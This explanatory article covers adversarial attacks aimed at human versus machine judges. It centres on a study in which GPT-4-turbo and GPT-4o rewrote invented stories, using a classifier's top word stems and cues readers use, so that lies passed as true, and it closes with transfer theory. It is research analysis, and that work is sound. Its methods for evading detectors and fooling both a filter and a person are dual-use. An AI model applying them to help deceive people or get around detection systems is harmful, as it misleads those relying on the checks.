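# Target alignment in adversarial attacks: how fitting an attack to a human or a machine judge changes its effect

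## What it means to aim an attack at a particular judge

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input, meant to make its judge reach the wrong verdict. The idea comes from research on machine learning, where the judge is usually a program, such as a spam filter or a network that labels photographs. An attacker can target human judges in much the same way, but a change that fools a program may have no effect on a person, and vice versa.

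*Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) describes an experiment in which a language model rewrote a false story about a mother's heart surgery to make it pass as true. The story's writer had read a short summary of someone else's experience and made up the rest. If the reader will be a person who takes rich detail as a sign of honesty, the rewrite should add detail. In one version, the coma becomes a medically induced coma and the waiting becomes "a few agonizing days". If the reader will be a program that counts words without access to their meaning, the rewrite should be chosen for the words it contains, and added detail doesn't help in itself. In a version written for such a program, the narrator takes comfort in "the recent expertise of the doctors". The odd word "recent" is there because the language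 model had a list of the ten word stems that weighed most in the program's verdicts, and "recent" was one of them.

A *judge* is the person, classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes), detector or language model that gives the verdict on an input. A *cue* is a property of the input on which a judge bases the verdict. In this example, the person's cue is detail and the program's cue is word counts. The *target* is the judge that the attacker designed or tuned the attack to mislead. An attack is *matched* if the target also gives the verdict and *mismatched* if another judge does. Any success that a mismatched attack still has is *transfer*. Kleinberg and colleagues call the match between the intended judge and the actual one *target alignment*, which is unrelated to the alignment of AI with human values.

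In target alignment, the target is the judge that an attack is meant to fool. In the security literature, a "targeted" attack is one meant to produce a particular wrong answer. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives the example of an intruder at a door with face recognition. The system has to mistake him for someone with access, because any other misidentification would leave him outside.

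### A mistake, not an invisible change

Many people think of an adversarial example as a picture with a change too small to see, which was the term's original meaning. According to *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term in 2013 for images that a network misclassified after an "imperceptible" alteration, and the usage then broadened. By 2017, Goodfellow and his co-authors were applying it to any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Goodfellow, who says he coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, prefers the later definition.

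The broader definition matters once people are among the judges. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that requiring the change to be invisible would rule out adversarial examples for people, because if a person's verdict on a picture changes, then what the person perceives has changed. Defining adversarial examples by departure from human judgement would also rule them out, because no human can be wrong if the human verdict is the standard.

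The point about human judgement seems conclusive, but the one about invisibility depends on what "imperceptible" means. A reader who sees only the rewritten surgery story has no original to compare it with, and may change her verdict without noticing any alteration. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) avoids this ambiguity by using the term *indistinguishable* for changes that a person could not detect even with the original at hand. It treats indistinguishability as one possible restriction on an attacker, and often an unrealistic one. Its example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past a program that recognises copyrighted video. He can crop the picture or film it off a television screen. His viewers can see that he has done so, but they don't mind as long as they can follow the fight.

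Gilmer and colleagues add that this is not unique to machine learning, since hand-written rules can also be fooled, and camouflage and disguises fool people. They see adversarial robustness as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once somebody optimises for it. For example, the amount of detail in a statement may be a decent cue to honesty, but only until liars learn to include it.

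The narrower usage persists. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) describes the changes as often imperceptible to humans. The introduction to the deception experiment does too, which is odd because three of the four kinds of rewriting in that study targeted people.

Goodfellow also points out that an adversarial example is, by definition, *meant* to cause a mistake, but may fail. If only successful attempts counted, every attack would have a success rate of 100% and there would be nothing to compare. A mismatched attack therefore still counts as an attack even if it has no effect on its judge.

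### When a changed verdict is a mistake

An attack has to be a *valid modification*, a change to the input that leaves the correct verdict as it was, because only then does a changed verdict count as an error. Replacing a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog would get the label "dog", but it isn't an attack, since "dog" is now the right answer.

Much of the literature studies tiny changes to images. According to Goodfellow, the purpose of keeping the change small was to make the right answer easy to know, not to hide the change from people. Researchers have labels only for the pictures in their collection, so they stay close to a labelled picture and assume that the label still holds. Ideally, they would alter a picture as much as they could without changing what it shows.

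Validity presupposes that there is a correct answer, and that it does not come from the judge under attack. Elsayed and colleagues use the example of prime numbers. Whether a number is prime does not depend on anybody's opinion, and people in a hurry are probably not very good at telling. The surgery story is nearly as clean. It is false because its writer did not live through the event, and no choice of words will alter that. (A language model with a free hand could still drift into telling some different story, so Kleinberg and colleagues checked that the rewritten versions kept the meaning of the originals.)

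It is harder to tell whether a judge has been fooled when the attack alters a picture. An altered photograph is, strictly, no longer a photograph of anything, so what it "really" shows is a slightly philosophical question. Elsayed and colleagues ask whether they fooled their viewers or changed the true class of the image. To address this, they separated the judge from the standard. The judges were people who saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second. The standard was the label that people gave the unaltered picture, together with the observation that the alterations generally did not change the answer of someone with unlimited time. This works for hurried viewers but not for viewers who can look as long as they like, because there is no more reliable human judgment to check theirs against. Elsayed and colleagues concede that a study of such viewers would need a better source of truth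 than human labelling.

With language models, there may be no independent standard for the correct answer. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) complain in *Position* that attacks on chatbots aim at "harmful" output, that nobody has a formal definition of harmful, and that researchers therefore ask another language model to decide. This makes the evaluation circular, since a defence that filters output in roughly the way the judging model does can score almost perfectly and still let through the cases both miss. Target alignment has the same problem, because an attack can never be shown to have fooled judge B if B supplies the correct answers.

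### What the attacker knows

To fit an attack to a judge, the attacker must know something about that judge. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, distinguishes three levels of knowledge. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works, but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Everything in between is *grey-box*. Goodfellow warns that authors use "black box" inconsistently and should specify the access they assume; it matters whether the attacker sees only the system's verdict or also its confidence score.

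The surgery story is a grey-box case for both judges. The language model that rewrote the story was told that the readers would look for detail. It was also given the program's type, the ten word stems with the most weight, and the probability of truth that the program had assigned to the original. It could not test successive versions and see how the score changed, as a white-box attacker could.

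A white-box attack on a person is impossible, because nobody can read the workings of a brain the way one can read a network's parameters. Attackers must instead rely on a known cue, such as detail, or on a *surrogate*, a model they can inspect that stands in for a judge they can't. They build the attack against the surrogate and hope that it transfers to the real judge. Goodfellow describes two ways to get a surrogate. Attackers can train a model on their own data, which leaves transfer partly to luck, or they can send inputs to the real judge and train the surrogate to copy its answers, which makes transfer more likely. Attackers also use several surrogates at once, reasoning that whatever fools five models will probably fool a sixth. Elsayed and colleagues did this to target people, using ten image networks, each with an added first layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does.

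### Measuring success

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are correct. A judge who gets 64 of 100 stories right has an accuracy of 64%, or 0.64.

The *chance level* is the score a judge would get by guessing. It is 50% with two equally common answers and 25% with four options per question. An attack that brings a judge down to chance makes the verdicts no more useful than guesses. A judge pushed below chance is still picking up a cue but now draws the wrong conclusion from it. When one of two answers is more common, a judge can score above 50% by always giving that answer. For example, if 60 of 100 stories are false, a judge who calls every story false scores 60% without reading any.

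*AUC* ("area under the curve") is for judges who give a score rather than just a yes or no. It is the probability that a randomly picked true story gets a higher score than a randomly picked false one. Suppose two true stories score 8 and 6, and two false ones score 7 and 3. The true story scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

*Cohen's d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. If readers rate true stories 7.0 on average and false ones 6.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5, then d is 0.33. This is a modest difference, corresponding to an AUC of about 0.59 if the ratings follow a bell curve. A successful attack pushes d towards zero, and a negative d means that readers found the false stories more convincing than the true ones.

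Some studies instead report an attack success rate, commonly the share of inputs judged correctly before the attack that the judge gets wrong after it. If a judge was right about 80 stories and the attack makes it wrong about 20 of them, the rate is 25%.

### Two judges, four results

Suppose an attack fitted to judge A lowers A's accuracy from 80% to 50%. We can't tell from this drop alone whether the attack is well fitted to A or simply strong. To find out, we need two attacks and two judges, with each attack tested on each judge. The table shows invented accuracies, in per cent, for five situations in which both judges score 80 when there is no attack.

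| Situation | Fitted to A, judged by A | Fitted to A, judged by B | Fitted to B, judged by A | Fitted to B, judged by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks fool everybody | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B is hard to fool | 50 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| The attack fitted to B is feeble | 50 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| B is hard to fool and the attack fitted to B is feeble | 50 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Each attack fools only its own target | 50 | 80 | 80 | 50 |

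All five rows begin with the same result, a 50 from judge A on the attack fitted to A. If the same attack gets an 80 from B, the fit may explain the difference, or B may just be harder to fool. An 80 from A on the attack fitted to B does not settle the question either, because that attack could be ineffective against anyone. The last two rows are identical in these three results. Only the fourth, B's result on the attack fitted to B, can establish that B can be fooled and that the second attack works on somebody.

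Statisticians call the pattern in the bottom row an interaction. One can summarize it in a single number by subtracting the average accuracy under matched attacks from the average under mismatched ones. The result is 30 points for the bottom row and zero for the top three. But it is also 15 for the fourth row, where no attack has fooled B, so it is safer to look at all four results.

The comparison is only fair if the two attacks differ in little besides their target, so both should use the same original inputs, attacker and amount of effort. Each judge also needs a score on unaltered inputs to show how much the attack lowered its performance. When one judge gives ratings and the other gives labels with probabilities, AUC is useful because it can be calculated for both.

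In practice, an attack aimed at a named target is often not very selective. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues, 2025) altered 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and gave them to three open language models of similar size. Each model was the target in turn, with the other two as comparisons. With standard methods, which swap words or garble letters, the damage to the target and the damage to the others rarely differed by more than 0.05 in accuracy, or about 14 questions. The paper's threshold for a selective attack was 0.10. This result is close to the top row of the table, and testing only the targets would not have revealed it.

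To make the attacks more selective, they added a rule to the search that accepts a changed question only if the target gets it wrong and the other two models still get it right. They report that attacks which hurt one model and spare the rest do exist, and can change which model performs best. But under that rule the attacker tests each question on the other models while building the attack, so those models are spared by design. A liar who rewrites a story for a human reader doesn't test it on the word-counting program, so if the program still detects the lie, the attack has simply failed to transfer.

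## An experiment with invented stories, human readers and a text classifier

The surgery story comes from Hippocorpus, a collection of about 5,000 short autobiographical stories that Sap and others published in 2020. They asked one group of people to recall something notable from the past six months, write a story about it and sum it up in two or three sentences. A second group made up stories from the summaries alone. Kleinberg and colleagues set aside 505 of these stories, 243 true and 262 invented, to test their judges and kept the other 4,542 to train classifiers.

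These lies are hard to spot. Every invented story is based on an event that happened to somebody, so the plot provides few clues. The true stories may describe events from months earlier, and their writers have probably forgotten some details. A judge who called all 505 stories false would be right 52% of the time.

### Scoring detail instead of honesty

People are bad at telling lies from truths. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which more than 24,000 people did, on average, only four percentage points better than guessing. The paper suggests that this is because people rely on the wrong cues, such as whether someone looks away, and because most cues are weak. Across 88 behaviours, the median difference between liars and truth-tellers is d = 0.10, so the two groups overlap almost completely.

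Verschuere and colleagues use only one cue, whereas the usual remedy is to train people to combine more. Their readers score how detailed a statement is, without trying to decide whether it is honest. The score covers descriptions of people, places, actions and timing, and how complete and concrete the statement seems overall. The researchers then treat a high score as a sign of truth. They call this rule of thumb the "use-the-best" heuristic.

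In two of the nine studies, readers judged 64 statements in which people described what they had just been doing on a university campus. Half of the writers had acted out the theft of an exam and were covering it up. When readers rated honesty in whatever way they liked, their average ratings sorted 50–52% of the statements correctly. When other readers scored detail, the figure was 65–67%. (Kleinberg and colleagues quote 65–70%, but the upper end comes from readers who scored how easily someone could verify a statement.) In another study, readers scored how much a speaker looked away, and this barely separated liars from truth-tellers. So a simple rule helps only if it uses a good cue.

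Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the last two of the nine studies with 549 new participants. Readers who scored only detail and had an explicit rule for turning the score into a verdict were right 67% of the time, against 64.2% for readers who used four cues. Without the rule, readers who scored only detail were right 62.4% of the time, slightly less often than those who used four cues. Ignoring the other cues seems to matter less than the 2023 paper suggested. But detail was one of the four cues, and every group did clearly better than guessing. For an attack on readers who use detail, it is enough that detail works as a cue.

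Verschuere and colleagues also anticipated the attack, warning that liars with more at stake may try to make their lies more credible by adding details.

### Two programs

The first classifier is a version of FLAN-T5, an openly available language model. Loconte, Russo and colleagues had adapted it to lie detection in *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (2023) by fine-tuning, or further training on labelled examples. Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with their 4,542 training stories. The resulting classifier labelled about 78% of the 505 test stories correctly.

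The second is the word-counting program from the surgery example, a *bag-of-words* model. It ignores word order, except that it counts some runs of two or three words as units. Before counting, the researchers removed very common words such as "the" and cut the rest down to their stems, so that "memorable" and "memorably" both became "memor". They kept only expressions that occur in at least 1% of the stories and vary enough between them to be useful, which left 321 counts per story. A support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for the boundary that best separates two classes, then used these counts to classify each story.

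This program classified 64% of the stories correctly. Its *recall*, the share of one kind of story that a judge identifies correctly, was 80% for invented stories but only 46% for true ones, so it labeled more than half of the true stories as false.

### Study 1: rewriting for "humans"

In the first study, GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model, rewrote each of the 262 invented stories in two ways. Under the *unguided* instruction, it had to write a version of about the same length that would appear truthful to humans. Under the *guided* instruction, it first read an explanation that truth-tellers like to give details that someone could check, such as named witnesses or card payments, and that liars avoid them. It then had to add details that nobody could check.

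A story about a holiday in Italy illustrates the difference. In the original, the writer and "me wife" rented a log cabin. The unguided version corrects the grammar and calls the cabin "charming". The guided version places the cabin in a lush forest by a lake that shimmers in the moonlight. The true stories were left unchanged.

The researchers recruited 981 people online, and each rated ten stories on a scale from 0 to 10. Some rated how detailed the stories were, and others rated truthfulness directly. About three people rated each version of a story, and the analysis uses their average. The typical participant took 11 minutes to rate ten stories of nearly 280 words each, about as long as it takes to read them once.

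| Invented stories | Readers scoring detail (*d*) | Readers judging truthfulness (*d*) | Word-counting program (accuracy) | Fine-tuned model (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.30 | −0.07 | 64% | 78% |
| Unguided rewrite | 0.21 | −0.25 | 64% | 71% |
| Guided rewrite | 0.09 (printed); 0.23 (from the averages) | −0.22 (printed); −0.07 (from the averages) | 65% | 77% |

On unaltered stories, scoring detail helped and judging truthfulness directly did not, as in 2023, but the benefit was much smaller. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that fading memories and the lack of a skilled interviewer made the true stories less distinctive, which may be right. They compare their 0.30 with a d of 0.97 from the earlier paper, but the two numbers measure different things. The 2023 figure is how consistently individual readers scored true statements above false ones, while the 2025 figure is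 how far apart the true and invented stories are, compared with the spread among stories. AUC is a fairer comparison, and it fell from about 0.71 to 0.58. Even this overstates the difference, because the earlier averages come from roughly ten to sixteen readers per statement instead of three, and averaging over more readers reduces the effect of individual differences between them.

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that rewriting made the heuristic ineffective, but their evidence for this in Study 1 is weak. With the unguided rewrites, d fell only from 0.30 to 0.21. They count 0.21 as chance because its 99% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from −0.02 to 0.44, which just includes zero. A 95% interval, which is more common in psychology, would exclude zero. More importantly, they did not test whether 0.21 is lower than 0.30, and with intervals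 this wide the difference could easily be noise.

The paper reports a significant interaction between the truth of the story, the kind of rewriting and the kind of judgement, which would mean that rewriting changed how much the heuristic helped. This is hard to reconcile with the averages in the paper's table. Readers who scored detail separated true from invented stories better than the other readers did, by 0.63 points on the unaltered stories, 0.77 on the unguided rewrites and 0.50 on the guided ones. With about 250 stories in each group, these differences are too similar to produce a significant interaction.

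The preprint's figures for the guided rewrites also contradict one another. For readers scoring detail, the average was 6.37 for true stories and 5.99 for invented ones, which gives a d of about 0.23. But the table gives a d of 0.09 and an AUC of 0.47, which would mean that the readers did worse than guessing. For readers judging truthfulness, the averages give a d of −0.07, the table gives −0.22, and the AUC of 0.56 points in the opposite direction to both. The two AUCs may have been swapped and the averages may be right, in which case the guided rewrites did no more damage to the heuristic than the unguided ones. Alternatively, both AUCs may have been calculated in the wrong direction, and the printed values of d may be right.

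The lowest score in the human results comes from the people who judged truthfulness directly. They found the unguided rewrites *more* believable than the true stories (d = −0.25). This makes sense given the instructions. GPT-4-turbo had to make the stories appear truthful, and these readers were judging truthfulness. Nothing in the unguided instruction mentioned detail, which was the only thing the other readers were scoring. A person who scores detail and a person who judges honesty are different judges, even if they are the same person on different days, and "humans" is too vague a target to cover both. (The change from −0.07 to −0.25 is also small enough to be noise, so one shouldn't lean on it too hard.)

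### An attack that did transfer

Neither instruction mentioned programs, so the attacks were mismatched to both classifiers. The rewrites had no effect on the word-counting program. The fine-tuned model lost seven points of accuracy on the unguided rewrites, but this understates the effect because accuracy also counts the true stories, which stayed the same. Its recall for invented stories fell from 80% to 65%, so it classified about 39 more of them as true.

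Kleinberg and colleagues mention the drop but say that attacks had no substantial effect on a program they weren't aimed at. A fifteen-point drop in recall seems substantial, particularly for an attack that required only one short instruction and no knowledge of the model.

On the guided rewrites, by contrast, the fine-tuned model's recall for invented stories was 77%, and its AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.85. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and the two printed examples support only a guess. In them, the guided rewrites keep most of the original wording and insert extra phrases, while the unguided ones rephrase nearly every sentence. If the fine-tuned model had learned something about how people word invented stories, rephrasing would remove more of that wording.

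### Study 2: rewriting for one judge or the other

Study 1 could not show target alignment, because every rewrite was meant for people. In the second study, Kleinberg and colleagues had GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, rewrite each invented story twice, once for readers who score detail and once for the word-counting program. They chose that program because they could trace which words it relied on, and because the rewrites in Study 1 had not affected it. A new group of 302 participants scored the stories for detail.

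As in the surgery example, GPT-4o had the information that the readers would take detail as a sign of truth, along with the program's probability for each original story and its ten most important word stems. Seven of the stems concern time ("ago", "year", "recent", "month ago", "day", "week ago", "last"), and the others are "event", "memor" and "also".

The list did not show whether a stem counted towards truth or against it, so GPT-4o had to work this out with no chance to check. In one sample, a story about the death of a dog, the original opens with "2 months ago" and the version for the program opens with "Recent months have been". This swaps one expression on the list for another, and nobody could tell from the instruction alone whether it helps.

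Here are the results as AUCs. The first row comes from Study 1.

| Invented stories | Readers scoring detail | Word-counting program |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Rewritten for readers | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Rewritten for the program | 0.61 | 0.48 |

Each attack reduced its target judge's performance to chance and left the other judge's performance about the same. The average AUC was 0.49 when the attack was aimed at the judge being tested and 0.63 when it was aimed at the other judge. This is what we would expect if each attack fools only its own target. Neither a weak attack nor a judge that is hard to fool can explain this pattern.

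For readers, d was −0.04 when the rewrite was meant for them and 0.36 when it was meant for the program. This time the paper tests the difference directly and finds it significant (p = 0.002), and the printed averages agree with the test. The preprint's interval for −0.04, given as −0.20 to 0.27, contains an error. Its midpoint is positive, so the signs are presumably swapped and it should run from −0.27 to 0.20, which doesn't change the conclusion.

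The rewritten stories account for only two thirds of the difference. Readers gave the invented stories an average of 6.93 for detail when GPT-4o had rewritten them for readers and 6.53 when it had rewritten them for the program. The average for the true stories, which were the same in both cases, rose from 6.87 to 7.07, and this accounts for the other third. The second group of readers may have been slightly more generous, or a true story may seem richer when the stories around it are sparse.

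The program's accuracy was 63% on the rewrites for readers and 51% on those for itself. One can rebuild both figures from its recall. With the rewrites for readers, it recognised 47% of the 243 true stories, or about 114, and 77% of the 262 invented ones, or about 202. That makes 316 out of 505, which is 63%. With the rewrites for the program, it recognised 46% of the true stories, about 112, and 55% of the invented ones, about 144. That makes 256 out of 505, which is 51%. The whole effect comes from the invented stories, as it should, since the true ones hadn't changed. (For the same reason the 46% and 47% ought to be identical. The discrepancy is tiny, and the paper does not explain it.)

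The program's accuracy was now 51%, although it still called 55% of the lies false. It also called 54% of the true stories false, as it had from the start, so a verdict of "false" no longer helped to tell lies from true stories. A program with a better record on true stories could have missed just as many lies and still scored well above chance.

Compared with the unaltered stories, the matched attack got about 65 more lies past the program. The unguided rewrites in Study 1 got about 39 more past the fine-tuned model, though they weren't aimed at it. The two studies used different programs and different rewriting models, so one can't conclude much from the ratio. But the Study 1 result does not fit the paper's statement that none of the mismatched attacks had the desired effect.

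The abstract makes the evidence look broader than it is. Kleinberg and colleagues give the same figures in *Legal and Criminological Psychology*, where the experiment appeared in 2025, as in the preprint: d = −0.07 and −0.04 for people facing matched attacks, 0.30 and 0.36 for people facing mismatched ones, and 63–78% for programs facing mismatched ones. In the preprint's tables, however, −0.07, 0.30 and 78% are results for unaltered stories. The −0.07 may instead refer to the guided rewrites, whose averages give the same value, but no attack produced the 0.30. For people, the evidence for target alignment is therefore one comparison from a single study, −0.04 for matched attacks against 0.36 for mismatched ones.

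### Were they still the same stories?

Kleinberg and colleagues checked in two ways that the rewrites kept the meaning of the originals. First, they compared each rewrite with its original using cosine similarity, a score between −1 and 1 that compares numerical representations of what two texts mean. The rewrites for the program averaged 0.95, and all of them scored above 0.80. The rewrites for readers averaged 0.91, and 98% scored above 0.80. This larger change in meaning is to be expected, since the instruction for those rewrites was in effect to add things.

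Second, a separate group of people compared stories with the summaries they were based on. They rated the rewrites about as realistic as the originals, with averages of 3.83 for the versions meant for readers, 3.85 for those meant for the program and 3.89 for the originals. The data favoured "no difference" by a factor of about 43. Together, the two checks make it unlikely that the attacks worked by changing the story's content.

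Length is a bigger worry. Longer stories have more room for detail, and the language models kept shortening them, despite instructions to keep to a similar length. In Study 1 the invented stories averaged 275 words before rewriting, 206 after the unguided rewrite and 263 after the guided one. In Study 2 they averaged 242 words if GPT-4o wrote for readers and 215 if it wrote for the program. The true stories were longer throughout. (The preprint gives their average as 311 words in Study 1 and about 360 in Study 2, which is strange for the same unaltered stories.)

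The result of the matched attack on readers is more impressive because the rewrites were much shorter than the true stories, yet readers found them just as detailed. The shortening makes the result of the mismatched attack harder to interpret. GPT-4o probably removed some detail when it cut the stories to 215 words, which would have helped readers see that they were false. This loss of detail may explain some of the gap between −0.04 and 0.36.

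The researchers also used a list of 10,000 English words to compare how common the words in each version were. The rewrites for readers used rarer words than the rewrites for the program (d = 0.94). By contrast, in an earlier experiment, a language model that had to pass as human chose simpler words. But adding detail to a story probably calls for more specific words than sounding like an ordinary person does. The paper gives no figure for the original stories, so it isn't clear whether the words became rarer in one version or more common in the other.

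### How much the experiment can support

GPT-4o had more information about the program than about the readers. For the program, it had a probability for each story and a list of words, while for the readers it had only a few sentences about detail. But only those sentences included instructions on what to do. Neither difference can explain why each attack failed on the other judge, but because of them the experiment can't show whether people or programs are easier to fool.

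Readers were also only slightly better than chance before the attack. Their AUC on unaltered stories was 0.58, so reducing them to chance took a drop of only 0.08. Attacking people who are good at the task would be more informative, such as the interviewers in one of the 2023 studies who scored detail on the spot and were right 79% of the time. In addition, nobody in Study 2 scored the unaltered invented stories, so its 0.36 has to be compared with the 0.30 from different readers in the previous study. We therefore cannot be certain that the mismatched attack had no effect on readers.

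The attacks were weak by the standards of the field. GPT-4o produced one version of each story and received no feedback on its score, while automated attacks on text classifiers often try thousands of versions. This strengthens the finding about matched attacks, because a single attempt was enough, but weakens the finding about mismatched attacks, because a more determined rewrite might still carry over to another judge. OpenAI has also replaced both rewriting models several times since, and Kleinberg and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot that better models may overtake.

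No rewrite was aimed at both the human readers and the classifier, but nothing in the results suggests that this would be difficult. A single rewrite could make a coma a few days longer and mention that it happened "a month ago", and a liar who expected to face both a program and a person could ask for both changes. The results therefore don't show that an attacker has to choose between the two judges.

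Participants in Study 1 knew that some of the stories were invented, but they were not told about the rewriting until afterwards. Readers might give less weight to a detail such as the moonlit lake if they knew that a language model may have added it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest testing this, along with a filter that checks for signs of rewriting before a program classifies a story.

They also point out that all of the attacks went in the same direction, from false to true. According to truth-default theory, people believe what they hear unless something makes them suspicious. If that is right, making a lie look true should be easier than making a truth look like a lie. This may not hold for programs. The word-counting program leaned towards "false", and with a program like that it might be easier to make an honest person look like a liar.

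The results for the program also depend heavily on this collection of stories. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Automated Verbal Deception Detection*, Loconte (2026) reports that fine-tuned language models reached an accuracy of up to 79% on the kinds of lies they had trained on but fell to chance on a new dataset, even without an attacker. Expressions such as "month ago" and "recent" look like cues specific to this collection, since the writers of the true stories had to pick an event from the past six months. A program trained on insurance claims would presumably rely on different words, so an attacker would need a new list. People also do not always invent the whole story. For *embedded* lies, where false details sit inside a truthful account, Loconte found that a fine-tuned model reached 64% accuracy at best.

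Finally, "machine" in Study 2 means only the simpler of the two programs. Kleinberg and colleagues never aimed a rewrite at the fine-tuned model or gave it the rewrites from Study 2. The fine-tuned model was the better lie detector, and the only one of the two that an attack meant for a different target had harmed. It is unknown whether a rewrite tuned to ten word stems would also have fooled it.

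## Why an attack on one classifier works or fails on another

The rewrites in the deception experiment mostly failed on judges they didn't target, but one still succeeded against the fine-tuned model. Simple geometry can explain both outcomes.

### Two judges who weigh the same cues

Suppose a judge scores how true a story seems by measuring its detail and its time words, multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. In this invented example, the weights for detail and time words are (1, 0.2) for a human reader and (0.1, 1) for a classifier. If we draw each pair of weights as an arrow on a graph, with detail on the horizontal axis and time words on the vertical axis, the reader's arrow points almost straight right and the classifier's points almost straight up. The angle between them, θ, is about 73°.

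An attack can be drawn as an arrow on the same sheet as the judge's weights, showing how much detail and how many time words it adds. The arrow's length is the size of the change, so adding 3 units of detail and 4 of time words makes a change of size 5. Only the part of the change that lies along the judge's arrow affects the score, so a change of a given size raises the score most when it points the same way as that judge's weights.

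Call the reader's weights a and the classifier's weights b. A change of size s fitted to the classifier raises the classifier's score by s|b|, where |b| is the length of b. A change of the same size fitted to the reader raises it by s|b| cos θ. The share of the effect that transfers is therefore

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Multiplying the weights cue by cue and adding the products gives a · b = 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.3. The lengths of a and b are about 1.02 and 1.005, so cos θ is about 0.29. An attack fitted to the reader therefore moves the classifier's score 29% as far as an attack fitted to the classifier would. The percentage is the same when an attack fitted to the classifier is used on the reader.

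An attack's effect transfers fully when two judges weigh their cues in the same proportions, so that cos θ is 1, and not at all when they have no cue in common, because the arrows are then at right angles. Past 90° the cosine is negative, and the attack has the opposite effect on the second judge. For example, if the reader took time words as a sign of evasion, adding them to sway the classifier would make the story less believable to the reader.

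In Study 2, the rewrite for readers took 0.02 off the word-counting program's AUC, and the rewrite for the program took off 0.19. The first is about a tenth of the second, which in this model would put the two judges about 84° apart. (AUC is not a score of this kind, and the 0.02 could easily be noise, so the angle is only an illustration.)

If the story has to convince both judges, the attacker can treat them equally by aiming halfway between the two arrows, at an angle of θ/2 to each. The story then keeps a fraction cos(θ/2) of its full effect on each judge, or about 0.80 here. Any other direction would have a smaller effect on at least one judge, because the two fractions can't add up to more than 2 cos(θ/2).

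A combined change of size 1 would consist of 0.67 units of detail and 0.74 units of time words. The attacker needs a change about 24% larger to regain the missing fifth of the effect. Even for judges at right angles, where neither single attack transfers, the combined attack keeps 71% of the effect. So a failure to transfer is weak evidence of how hard it would be to fool both judges on purpose, as an attacker must when a filter and a person both read a message.

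These figures depend on how one measures the size of a change. Under Euclidean length, a change counts as smaller when its additions are spread over several cues. But writers add whole words and details, so counting the additions may be more realistic. With ten additions, the best attack on the reader is ten details and no time words, which has only a tenth of the effect on the classifier that ten time words would have. Ten time words have a fifth of the effect on the reader that ten details would have, so transfer is no longer equal in both directions. The best combined attack now keeps about 58% of the maximum effect on each judge, instead of 80%. However, a single phrase can affect both judges, as "a few agonizing days" adds both a detail and a time word.

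Real judges aren't linear either. The tenth detail probably adds less than the first, and too many may make a reader suspicious.

### From weights to gradients

A neural network has no fixed weight for each cue, but for any particular input, one can calculate how much the network's error would rise if each part of the input changed slightly. These numbers form the *gradient*, which plays the same role as the weights close to that input. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) used the gradient to derive the cosine formula for classifiers in general. To a first approximation, an attack built on a surrogate adds cos θ times as much error as a white-box attack would, where θ is the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the real judge's. They call cos θ the *gradient alignment*.

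They tested the formula on handwritten 8s and 9s with several kinds of classifier. They trained each surrogate on 5,900 images that had not been used to train the real judge. The better two classifiers' gradients aligned, the more similar the attacks on them were, and the larger the share of the white-box damage that transferred. An attacker with no access to the real judge can't measure its gradient, so alignment is more useful for explaining transfer than for choosing a surrogate.

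Alignment gives only the share of an attack's effect that transfers. The size of the effect also depends on the real judge's sensitivity, which is the length of its gradient (|b| in the two-judge model). At 73°, a mismatched attack on one judge would have more effect than a matched attack on another judge a quarter as sensitive. Demontis and colleagues could reduce sensitivity by regularisation, a training penalty that keeps a model simple. Within each type of classifier, the more heavily regularised version was harder to fool.

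Simple models also made better surrogates, even when they had only a fifth of the training data. A complicated model's error rises and falls irregularly from one input to the next, and many of the peaks are due to chance features of its training set. An attack that uses one of these peaks exploits a weakness that other classifiers probably don't share. But fooling a simple surrogate takes a larger, more visible change to the input.

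Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, also show that an attack's effect depends on how its size is measured. On the digits, attacks built on most other classifiers fooled the forests with small changes. One tree tested whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that slightly changes nearly every pixel will cross some threshold like this in almost every tree. But when Demontis and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious Android apps, they could only add features to an app, and at most 30 of them. The forests resisted these attacks much better, because so few changes rarely affected every tree. Rewriting a story seems closer to the Android attacks.

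In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) built attacks on five types of digit classifier and tried each on the others. An attack on a logistic regression, a simple linear method, fooled a support vector machine 91% of the time and a decision tree 87% of the time. Decision trees were the easiest to fool, with error rates of 47–89% depending on which classifier the attack was built on, and neural networks were the hardest, with 0.8–38%. However, the attacks built on decision trees made changes less than a tenth as large as the others, so some of the low error rates may be due to a weak attack rather than a robust classifier.

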